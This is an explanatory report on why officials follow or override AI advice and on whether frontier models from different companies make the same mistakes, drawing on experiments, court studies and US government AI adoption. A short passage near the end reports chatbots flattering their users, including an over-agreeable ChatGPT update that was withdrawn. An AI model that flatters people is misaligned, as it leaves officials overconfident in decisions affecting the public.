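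Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, added a career motive. In this experiment 450 remote workers sorted images with help from an AI, and a human resources evaluator's feedback could win them a longer contract. Workers followed the AI less when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their performance suffered, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Reassuring the evaluator about the workers' strong record did not solve the problem. Workers feared that relying heavily on the AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement, which they considered essential for working with AI.

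Both experiments measure what workers fear, and evaluators may be more forgiving than workers expect. But some evidence suggests the fear is justified. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, cite research by Reif and co-authors (2025) finding that people see workers who use AI as more replaceable. Weitzner cites a finding by Shaffer and colleagues that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. However, an employer might think less of an official for relying on an AI every day and still not blame her when it makes a mistake.

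### What tennis umpires did

An audience can see a tennis umpire's mistakes at once. In 2006, professional tournaments began letting players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that shows where the ball landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 men's matches from before this change with 589 from after it. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in all of them, so the researchers could check even the calls that nobody challenged.

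After the change, umpires called more close balls in. Among balls that landed within 20 millimetres of the line, the share of out balls called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, and the share of in balls called out fell by 4.1 points. Almog and colleagues think this is because a mistaken "out" call causes more trouble than a mistaken "in" call. It stops the rally, so when Hawk-Eye shows that the ball was in, the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

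The umpires' overall accuracy did not measurably change. They made fewer of the mistakes that were most awkward to have corrected in public, and more of the other kind. They also seemed to react to individual corrections. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, their next close calls shifted in the direction that would avoid repeating the mistake.

Umpires make their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's answer, so these results don't show whether people follow advice. They could also reflect a fear of being publicly corrected by a person or a machine. But an official whose decisions an AI will later check is in a similar position. Even without seeing the AI's answer first, she may favour the decision that would be less embarrassing to have reversed.

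### Does the public excuse an official who followed an algorithm?

The legal scholar Harry Surden has argued that a judge is safer following a risk score. If she releases a defendant with a high score and he commits another crime, critics can blame her for ignoring the score, while a judge who followed it can cite it in her defense.

Researchers tested this argument by asking almost 2,800 Americans about an imaginary judge who was sentencing a repeat drunk driver. The judge put the driver on probation, and he drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Some people read that the judge had decided alone, others that the judge had agreed with an algorithm's recommendation of probation, and others that the judge had overridden an algorithm's recommendation of prison. Everyone then rated how much the judge was to blame.

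Following the algorithm did not protect the judge. On a scale from 0 to 100, people blamed a judge who followed it about 9 points more, and a judge who overrode it about 6 points more, than a judge who decided alone. The difference between following and overriding could easily be due to chance. People also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect, and neither kind of advice changed how likely people were to vote for the judge.

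A repeat of the experiment with about 1,400 more people found smaller differences in the same direction, all of which could have been due to chance. Many of these participants thought a judge who had followed the algorithm should have relied more on her own judgement, and some pointed out that judges "hold the office". Those who thought she should have relied more on her own judgement blamed her more, which may help explain why the advice offered no protection.

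The answers also depended on respondents' trust in experts. When the judge had overridden the algorithm, those with the most trust blamed her about a third more than those with the least. An official who answers to a ministry full of specialists might therefore be wise to follow an AI's advice, even if an official who answers to sceptical voters could safely ignore it.

These results count against the idea that the public will excuse an official for following an algorithm. But respondents read about one judge and one death. They did not learn whether other judges would have made the same decision, or whether hundreds of courts had received the same bad advice. Keynes's remark was about people who fail alongside their peers, and that case still needs testing.

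### Judges seem to expect protection anyway

Judges may behave as though following an algorithm protects their reputations. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied bail decisions in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent, which Albright (2025) revised to 30 to 40 per cent. According to Almog and colleagues, the recommendations had this effect even when the information about risk was the same, so the judges were not just responding to new information about the defendants.

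Albright's explanation is that a visible mistake, such as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, harms the judge less if she was following a recommendation. But a judge might also follow a recommendation because it saves effort or because she assumes that its designers know best. If Albright is right, the judges expected protection in much the same situation where the people surveyed did not give it. The judges may have misread the public, or they may have been thinking of others, such as colleagues, newspapers or the officials who introduced the algorithm.

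*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants broke the law or missed court while awaiting trial about as often as before, so following the advice more often seems to have achieved little.

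Newspapers may report it when a judge wrongly releases someone, but nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Judges who wanted to look tough before an election would have detained more people with or without an algorithm. The finding therefore shows that public scrutiny pushed judges towards detention, where mistakes are less visible, and that they followed the algorithm when it recommended detention. It does not show that scrutiny makes judges follow algorithms in general.

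People are unlikely to blame a judge for departing from a risk-assessment tool's advice if her colleagues ignore it too. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an account of interviews with 23 criminal judges and other court officials in one American state, where a tool estimated the risk that defendants would reoffend. The judges routinely ignored the tool and called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and some officials did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it.

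### Does it matter whether the AI gives reasons?

Li and colleagues distinguish two ways an official and an AI can disagree. Suppose a planning officer is ready to approve an extension and an AI recommends refusal. The AI may have detected a window overlooking the neighbour's garden that she missed in the drawings. She can change her mind without much embarrassment, because anyone can miss a window. But if she had already seen the window and thought it unimportant, changing her mind means admitting that the AI has better judgement.

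In their model, less able officials refuse to make that admission if their evaluators can see the AI's reasons. The most able officials trust their own judgement and stick to their decisions, so the less able do the same to avoid standing out. But if the AI gives only a recommendation, even the most able officials may follow it, because it could have detected something they missed. Less able officials can then follow it too without revealing that they are less able. Li and colleagues show that hiding the reasons can make decisions more accurate on average if enough officials are less able than the AI. Letting officials consult the AI in private can also help.

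Neither remedy suits a public office well. A planning officer may have to explain a refusal to the applicant, and "the AI recommended it" is unlikely to satisfy people who expect her to use her own judgement. Hiding the reasons also works by leading able officials to set aside information that conflicts with the AI's answer. This is harmless if the AI is usually right when it and the officials disagree. If it isn't, the agency has made following the AI safer for officials and lost the objections that would have exposed its mistakes.

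### When is following the AI the safer choice?

An official protects her reputation by following an AI if her evaluators think that able colleagues would have followed it too. They are most likely to think so if they believe nobody in the office can improve on the AI's answers, or if the AI tends to agree with respected experts. She has more reason to follow it if she is unsure of her own ability, and if overriding it could lead to a visible disaster while following it could lead only to a mistake that nobody will notice.

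Following the AI is riskier for an official's reputation if her evaluators know that the best officials sometimes catch its mistakes, if they appointed her for her independent judgement, or if the record shows that she and the AI saw the same facts and she gave way. An official who wants to look able then has a reason to override even good advice. Overriding can make her look able even if nobody ever learns which decisions were right. In the original example, skilled workers disagree with the algorithm in 38 per cent of all cases, so an unskilled worker whose forecasts nobody checks could look skilled by overriding it as often as they do.

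Both pressures weaken when an official's future does not depend on her reputation. Weitzner points out that workers would use the algorithm efficiently if their long-term pay were fixed regardless of what their managers thought of them, although such contracts might mainly attract unskilled workers. Many officials are paid in roughly this way, so they may have less reason than a fund manager or a remote worker to hide behind an AI or compete with it.

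Seniority may matter more. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models experts who choose between a risky option that will test their ability and a safe one that reveals nothing about it. Under certain conditions, experts with better reputations need stronger evidence before they take the risk, because they have more to lose from a failure than to gain from a success. The paper is not about AI, but following an AI could be the safe option if everyone does it.

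Suppose, as before, that skilled officials are right 80 per cent of the time and unskilled ones 60 per cent, and that an override will succeed or fail in public. An official with a reputation of 0.5 gains by overriding only if she is more than 70 per cent sure she is right. An official with a reputation of 0.8 must be more than 76 per cent sure. The most respected officials, whose objections would matter most, could then be slower to object than their juniors.

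The same official may face both pressures. In routine cases, where a mistake would do little harm, she can sometimes override the AI to show that she thinks for herself. In a case that could lead to a public inquiry, she may prefer a decision that matches the AI's recommendation on file, even if she doubts it. An agency that measured only how often its officials overrode the AI could conclude that they were independent, even if they followed it in the cases where their doubts mattered most.

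## Do frontier models from different companies make the same mistakes?

An official who doubts an AI's advice can put the same question to another company's frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AIs available. How much she learns depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. She can't tell this from each model's accuracy alone, just as the risk of each loan was not enough to rate a CDO. Suppose each model answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are right almost 99 per cent of the time when they agree. If they always err on the same questions, they always agree and are right only 90 per cent of the time, so the second answer raises her confidence without justification.

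### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can make a group's decisions worse even if the algorithm is more accurate than each member's own judgement. In their model, two firms take turns in random order to hire one person each from the same group of candidates, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

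Suppose there are three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. The table shows how often each method puts her in each position.

| | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own staff | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| The algorithm | 65% | 10% | 25% |

The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff. But if both firms use it, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them hires the outstanding candidate 75 per cent of the time. If both rely on their own staff, the figure is 81 per cent, because the second firm's staff may spot her after the first firm's have overlooked her.

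But neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm has a 37.5 per cent chance of hiring her if it uses the algorithm too, and a 36 per cent chance if it relies on its own staff. If the rival relies on staff, the firm's chances are 50 per cent with the algorithm and 41 per cent with its own staff.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm with this effect exists no matter how accurate the staff are. It does harm even without a sudden shock. A much better algorithm would still be an improvement. If it put the outstanding candidate last only 10 per cent of the time, two firms sharing it would hire her 90 per cent of the time.

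Later work suggests the harm is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that one shared algorithm could combine the information in many separate ones. In its simulations, firms that shared a combined algorithm made better hires than firms that used separate ones.

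Planning officers do not compete for applicants, so the hiring result does not apply to them directly. But a wrongly refused applicant can appeal or apply elsewhere, and this helps only if the next office does not repeat the mistake.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so they looked only at questions that both had got wrong.

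| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even after the researchers accounted for which company had made them. This is a problem for officials, who would naturally prefer the most accurate models. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did, by about 2 percentage points on the HELM leaderboard and almost 7 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

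The researchers also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions. They then imagined 20 firms with the same vacancy, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. But firms that all judged perfectly would interview the same quarter and reject everyone else, so this result shows that the models agreed about who was unsuitable, but not whether they were wrong.

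### What are three similar advisers worth?

Officials often have to predict what will happen, which is harder to test with multiple-choice questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on each of 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70 per cent had an error of −0.3 if the event happened and 0.7 if it did not.

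The correlation between GPT-4o's errors and Claude's was 0.82. The other two pairs of models had correlations of about 0.75 and 0.74, and the average across all three pairs was 0.77.

A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent advisers. Suppose n advisers are equally accurate, and every pair has an error correlation of r. If each adviser's error has a variance of σ², the average of their answers has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With N independent advisers it would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives:

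N = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With three advisers and a correlation of 0.77, that is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. The table shows the result for other numbers of advisers and other correlations.

| Error correlation | 3 advisers | 6 advisers | 100 advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Spiro says the three models are worth about 1.3 independent advisers, but by this formula 1.3 is the most that any number of such models could be worth. He cites earlier research in which correlations between human forecasters' errors were typically 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are worth about two independent advisers.

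However, a high correlation on this measure does not necessarily mean the models share a misconception. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would always be identical. Some of the 0.77 correlation must reflect events that nobody could have foreseen. But all three models also made the avoidable mistake of overestimating how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

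The models' training data may also have included some of the answers, because Spiro questioned them in 2025 about events decided between 2019 and 2025. On 27 per cent of the questions, all three were extremely confident and correct. Leaving those questions out raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.78. The study is also one author's preprint, it used a single form of prompt, and companies have since replaced all three models with more capable ones.

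### Have the models' errors spread to people?

Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had begun to copy AI. He compared the Metaculus community's forecasts before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open at both times. The forecasts had moved towards those the models would have given, but also towards the truth. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, Spiro could detect no separate influence from the models.

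The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than any model, so they had little reason to copy the models. A busy official with no forecasting record might behave differently.

Before ChatGPT's launch, the community had overestimated the same kinds of event as the models did. Their biases had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro infers that the models inherited people's biases from the text they learned from. With so few topics, the correlation could be due to chance, and the resemblance disappeared in questions decided after the launch. But if he is right, AI models make some of the same mistakes as well-informed people, so an official who was wrong along with the AI might look competent, for the reason Scharfstein and Stein gave.

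### Newer models

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested newer models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts, while those of xAI's Grok 4 differed more. The researchers, who work at a forecasting company, looked for the best team of five forecasts from these four models and a fifth they had trained for forecasting. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because another model could take its place.

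This is indirect evidence that Grok 4's mistakes were different, since its forecasts were only the third most accurate on their own. The test was small and the researchers gave no margin of error, so the order of the models is more reliable than the exact scores.

In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches before they were played, so none could have learned the results in training. Their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94. But good forecasters should agree about which team is the favourite, so this correlation doesn't show whether the models made the same mistakes.

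*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the mistakes six frontier models made when judging which of two AI-written answers was better. On average, the models were right 89 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.44, which makes the six equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. A majority vote was right 90 per cent of the time, hardly more often than a typical model alone. Using models from different companies did not help, because their errors were about as correlated (0.42 per pair) as those of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The frontier models shared far fewer errors with smaller, openly available models, but adding less capable models did not always make the vote more accurate.

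Legal questions are closer to an official's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. Yet an official who followed the majority vote would have been right only 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for one who used the best single model. Weaker models' votes probably account for some of that gap.

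Some pairs of models make different mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares how far models' responses deviated from what was wanted on 62 tasks. The average correlation was 0.90 among eight of the models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two that deviated least. This goes against the finding that better models make more similar mistakes, and it means an agency would have to test the particular models it uses for shared mistakes on its own kind of case.

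### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Even models with nothing in common would tend to fail on the same hard questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement a researcher expects. Garg also worked on the study of 350 models and Raghavan on the hiring model, so they are partly criticizing a field they helped create.

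Suppose half the questions are easy and every model gets them right. The other half are hard, and each model independently has a 40 per cent chance of getting each one right, so each model is right 70 per cent of the time overall. A researcher who knew only that figure and assumed the models' errors were independent would expect two models to both be wrong on 9 per cent of questions (30 per cent of 30 per cent). They are actually both wrong on 18 per cent. The correlation between their errors is 0.43 across all questions, but zero among the hard ones.

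When Jo and colleagues adjusted the leaderboard data for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. Some excess agreement remained on Hugging Face, where the models fell into two groups that seemed to reflect their developers and the earlier models they were based on.

This does not prove that the HELM models err independently. The researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models get wrong because of a shared gap in their knowledge looks hard. For example, when Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors seemed almost unrelated. The similarities appeared only when they added other companies' models for comparison. They also proved that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

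A faulty answer key could also make models seem to share mistakes, because every model that gave the correct answer would be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checks for this in a test where small models estimated quantities. About 5.5 per cent of the questions had suspect answers, but removing those questions made little difference. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth fewer than two independent ones.

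The cause of a shared mistake matters to an agency deciding how to respond, though it makes no difference to someone harmed by the decision. If the question is hard for everyone, replacing one model with another, or with a human expert, may not help. But if the models share a gap in their training, someone with different information may notice what they all missed.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show in *Monoculture Robust Learning* how such a gap could arise. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand belongs to an unusual group, and several companies train their models on the same 1,000 past cases. There is a 37 per cent chance that those cases include nobody from the group. If so, every model may reject the group's members, even though each model is very accurate overall. Training more models on the same cases would not help, but training on about 4,600 cases would reduce the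 chance of missing the group to 1 per cent. The theory concerns simpler programs than language models, but frontier models also learn from much of the same public text.

### Advice on questions with no agreed answer

Shared mistakes are harder to measure in policy advice, because people often disagree about which answer is right. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) distinguishes between shared errors and shared preferences. Searches in October 2026 found no test of whether models released that year make the same mistakes on questions of policy or strategy, though one may exist. The available studies of such questions mostly use older models, and they measure whether models give the same advice, not whether it is good.

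On foreign policy, models from different companies can disagree widely. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gave four models the texts of 5,555 United Nations resolutions and asked whether they would support, oppose or abstain on each. GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.5 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.8 per cent and China's DeepSeek 37.8 per cent. Each model had to reply with a single word, so some of the difference may come from how readily each model agrees. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) also found that models used different strategies in simulated international crises.

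Business advice was much more uniform. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave leading models seven common dilemmas. The models mostly favored distinctive products over standard ones, using AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and long-term plans over short-term ones. According to NYU Stern, where Levina teaches, they chose the same fashionable strategies almost every time, whatever the company's circumstances. If the best strategy depends on those circumstances, the models must be giving some companies bad advice, and a company that asks another model for a second opinion will probably get the same advice.

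Even copies of a single model do not always agree. In experiments by Kartik Anand and three co-authors, published in the European Central Bank's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), language models acting as investors decided whether to withdraw money from a fund. They never withdrew when the fund's prospects were strong. When its prospects were middling, economic theory allowed either everyone to stay or everyone to leave, because each investor should do what it expects the others to do. Identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some withdrew and others stayed.

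The copies acted more alike when the researchers gave each one its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund. That information gave them a basis for choosing between the two outcomes, which the original instructions had not provided. Simpler trading programs that learned by trial and error instead all withdrew together, even when the fund's prospects were strong.

These results suggest that officials who use the same model may receive different advice. But they come from copies of one model answering a question with two defensible answers, so they do not show whether different companies' models make the same mistakes when only one answer is right. The copies' disagreement is also less useful than a second expert's opinion, because they all had the same knowledge. An official could ask the same model several times and keep the answer she liked best, much as issuers shopped for the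 most favourable credit rating.

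## Could officials come to follow one model together?

Models that make the same mistakes are a problem for government only if many officials act on their recommendations. Officials now use AI on a very large scale, but most of the documented use is for tasks other than getting recommendations.

### What officials use AI for

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US government agencies, has negotiated cheap access to several companies' models. In May 2026 one of its directors said these deals had made AI available to about 3.4 million staff, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* reports that 3.5 million federal employees used ChatGPT, but that is probably the number who could use any of the tools. OpenAI says just over 1 million government employees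 have access to ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, began with Google's Gemini. In September 2026 it added ChatGPT and Grok for 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Later that month, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that more than 2 million people had used the platform in a single week. At the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel department, every employee has six rival assistants and more than 70 per cent actively use at least one, according to the office's head of technology (quoted in MeriTalk's *OPM Gives Every Employee Access to 6 AI Tools Through OneGov*).

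Most of this is clerical or technical work. Thousands of State Department staff use an internal chatbot to summarise, draft and translate, and about 100 Treasury engineers were using Anthropic's products to write code, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Outside defence and intelligence, US agencies declared about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, though most were still being planned or piloted, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

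Clerical work can still affect decisions. The British government has used an AI tool called Consult to speed up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. If such a tool leaves an objection out of its summary, the minister may never consider it. Senior managers at UBS had a similar problem when their internal reports left out the bank's super senior tranches.

A few politicians have asked chatbots for advice on decisions. In 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a "second opinion". He asked them what others had done and whether his government should think the opposite, according to PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'*. Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT for policy advice when he was Britain's technology secretary. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports,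 based on a freedom of information request, that his successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, do not use chatbots for ministerial business.

Kristersson's admission drew criticism even though nobody had shown that a chatbot had led him to a bad decision. The British government's spokesperson stressed that ministers make the final decisions "as the public would expect". Even using AI for drafting can be embarrassing. After a newspaper photographed one of the prime minister's aides asking ChatGPT about a speech, Downing Street pointed out that the draft already existed, and the speech turned out not to have used the suggestions (LBC's *Andy Burnham cracks ChatGPT joke during PMQs after aide spotted using AI*). These politicians seem to expect, as the workers in Almog's experiments did, that people will think less of them for relying on AI.

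### Did chatbots supply the American tariff formula?

When President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April 2025, users on X noticed that several chatbots recommended much the same formula as the White House's. If the White House had taken its formula from a chatbot, AI advice would already have changed the terms of world trade.

The formula divides America's trade deficit with a country by its imports from that country, then halves the result. If America buys $100 billion of goods from a country and sells it $40 billion, the deficit is $60 billion, the ratio is 60 per cent and the tariff is 30 per cent. The official version also included two terms written as Greek letters. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) explains that they cancel out because the government set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1.

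The evidence for the claim is that the answers match. The writer Rohit Krishnan asked ChatGPT for "an easy way" to calculate tariffs that would put America on "even playing fields" over its trade deficit. He reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave the same answer, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did ChatGPT write US tariff policy?* The technology site The Verge got similar results when it tried this, Fortune (2025) reported.

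But few other answers fit the question. It called for an easy calculation and mentioned the trade deficit, so a person might well have suggested the same ratio. Gizmodo pointed out that chatbots imitate what people often post online. The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump’s whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) found that the formula resembled a method that Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, had published during the president's first term. The White House and the chatbots could both have drawn on that method.

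Accounts of the decision also point to Navarro. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Even Bigger Tariffs in Push by China Hawk Navarro* (2025) reports that he urged the president to adopt either a flat 25 per cent tax on imports or a formula based on trade deficits. A later book by two *New York Times* reporters says Trump and Navarro worked out the rates together, according to Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, denied that the administration had used AI to compile the tariff list (CBS News' *Howard Lutnick says AI wasn't used to calculate Trump's tariffs*). His denial is weaker evidence than the other accounts because he was defending the policy at the time.

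The Washington Post's reporters could not establish exactly who proposed the formula, so an aide may have consulted a chatbot without telling anyone. But the match is weak evidence, and Navarro is a more likely source. Even if the claim were true, it would involve only one government. Neither this case nor those of Kristersson and Kyle shows several officials or governments making the same bad decision because of the same AI advice.

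The people around Trump conformed to him rather than to a model. Officials had developed more sophisticated formulas and, according to the Post, left him to judge the merits of each. According to the book, his trade representative stayed silent when Trump dismissed figures from the representative's own office. When the criticism began, Trump blamed Navarro.

Krishnan's test is still a useful warning. If six governments had asked four rival chatbots that question, they might all have received the same crude formula and taken the chatbots' agreement as a sign that the formula was good.

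### How does AI advice compare with ratings and VaR?

| | Credit ratings | Value-at-Risk | AI advice in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Three large agencies | Each bank's own model, of a common type | Several competing companies |
| Official approval | SEC recognition | Supervisors approved each bank's model | Security checks and government contracts |
| Did rules require it? | Yes, for many banks, insurers and funds | Banks could choose it, and it then set their capital | The US deals give access without requiring anyone to follow the advice |
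| Could evaluators see it? | Yes, ratings were public | Supervisors and managers could | Often only the official can |
| Who paid? | The issuer of the debt | The bank that used the model | The government that uses it, at a discount |
| When did errors show? | After years, then all at once for mortgages | Some within days, the worst only in a crisis | After days, after years or never |

Officials have more suppliers to choose from than investors had, and can switch more easily. Early in 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Treasury said its engineers had moved to other companies' tools "easily". A judge later ruled that the government must lift the ban for civilian agencies, and in October the GSA signed a new deal with Anthropic. Banks could not have given up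 Moody's so quickly, because their capital rules depended on its ratings. But the ban shows that one political decision can push many agencies towards the remaining suppliers at once, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice.

Offering officials several assistants does not guarantee that they will use different ones either. The Office of Personnel Management offers six so that its staff can switch to the best one as the companies overtake one another, but if they all do that, they will all be using the same assistant.

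Government approval of AI tools is mostly about security. The clearance that lets agencies use Anthropic's government product for sensitive but unclassified work covers data protection, not the quality of the product's advice. An official might still take the clearance as an endorsement, much as the SEC's recognition gave the rating agencies a status they had not earned through accuracy.

Officials may defer to AI even if no rule requires it. The US government lost about 317,000 employees in 2025 and hired roughly 68,000, according to figures from its personnel director in IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?* (2026). An official responsible for technology at the Department of Agriculture has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Someone with no time to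 check a recommendation will accept it whether or not she is worried about blame. Officials may also face some career pressure to use AI. The Transportation Department's senior AI adviser told a conference that "the worst thing you can do is not be innovative". An official whose superiors agree with him may be safer using AI than avoiding it, even if voters dislike it.

Unlike a credit rating, AI advice can remain private. US National Archives guidance exempts AI use for "personal convenience" from record-keeping rules, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026).

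Governments pay for the AI advice they use, as investors paid for credit ratings until the 1970s, when bond issuers began to pay instead. The AI supplier therefore has no equivalent of a bond issuer to please, but it may have its own interest in the answer. Kyle was responsible for technology policy when he asked ChatGPT for policy advice, and OpenAI had a great deal to gain or lose from his decisions. The advice wasn't necessarily biased, but OpenAI had a conflict of interest, as Moody's would if it rated its own bonds. The newest US deals also charge by use, so a company earns more if agreeable answers lead officials to ask more questions.

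Some bad advice would quickly come to light. Share prices, for example, fell sharply within days of the tariff announcement. Other mistakes, such as wrongly refusing a planning application, may never be discovered.

### Where the comparison is weaker

Everyone who looks up a bond's rating sees the same one, but two officials with the same problem will usually describe it to a chatbot in different words and may get different answers. Krishnan's chatbots might have agreed less if he had asked for something harder. But a government agency can remove much of this variation by giving its chatbot standing instructions that apply to every employee's questions.

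Chatbots also tend to flatter their users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a few days because it had made the chatbot too agreeable. Suppose one official favours a new road and her colleague opposes it. A flattering chatbot will tell her that the road is a good idea and tell him that his objections are sound. Both will be more confident than they should be, but they will still disagree, so this is not herding. Flattery is more dangerous if everyone in the office already favoured the road, since the chatbot will then seem to confirm their shared view.

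AI companies replace their models every few months, so a mistake that is common in spring may be gone by autumn. Bank capital rules, by contrast, relied on the same rating agencies for years. But frequent replacement makes it hard to build a record of how good a model's advice is. Investors could look up how S&P's company ratings had performed since 1981. A government agency that spends a year checking a model's advice may find that it no longer uses the model. An update can also bring a new mistake to every user of the updated model at about the same time.

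An official can ask an AI for its reasons and for the best argument against its recommendation. If she doubts the recommendation, the answers may give her something to put on file when she overrides it. They may also give her a persuasive case for a decision she has already made. If the model lacks an important fact, that fact will be missing from both arguments.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that most public decisions have no market price, so one council's mistake over a parking permit puts no pressure on other councils to repeat it. The exceptions are decisions where governments buy or sell in the same market, for example when they borrow money or compete for vaccines, food or fuel.

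### Where the comparison is stronger

A bad credit rating misled people who dealt in that debt, whereas a single AI model can advise on taxes, policing and farm subsidies. If its advice favours fashionable ideas, as models' advice did when researchers asked them for business strategy, the same preference could appear in unrelated departments.

People who check officials' work may also use the same model. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reports that the GSA's new Claude deal covers all three branches of the federal government, as well as state and local governments. One official could use a model to write a report to Congress, and a congressional aide could use the same model to look for weaknesses in it. The aide might miss what the official missed, just as UBS's risk controllers missed what its traders had missed.

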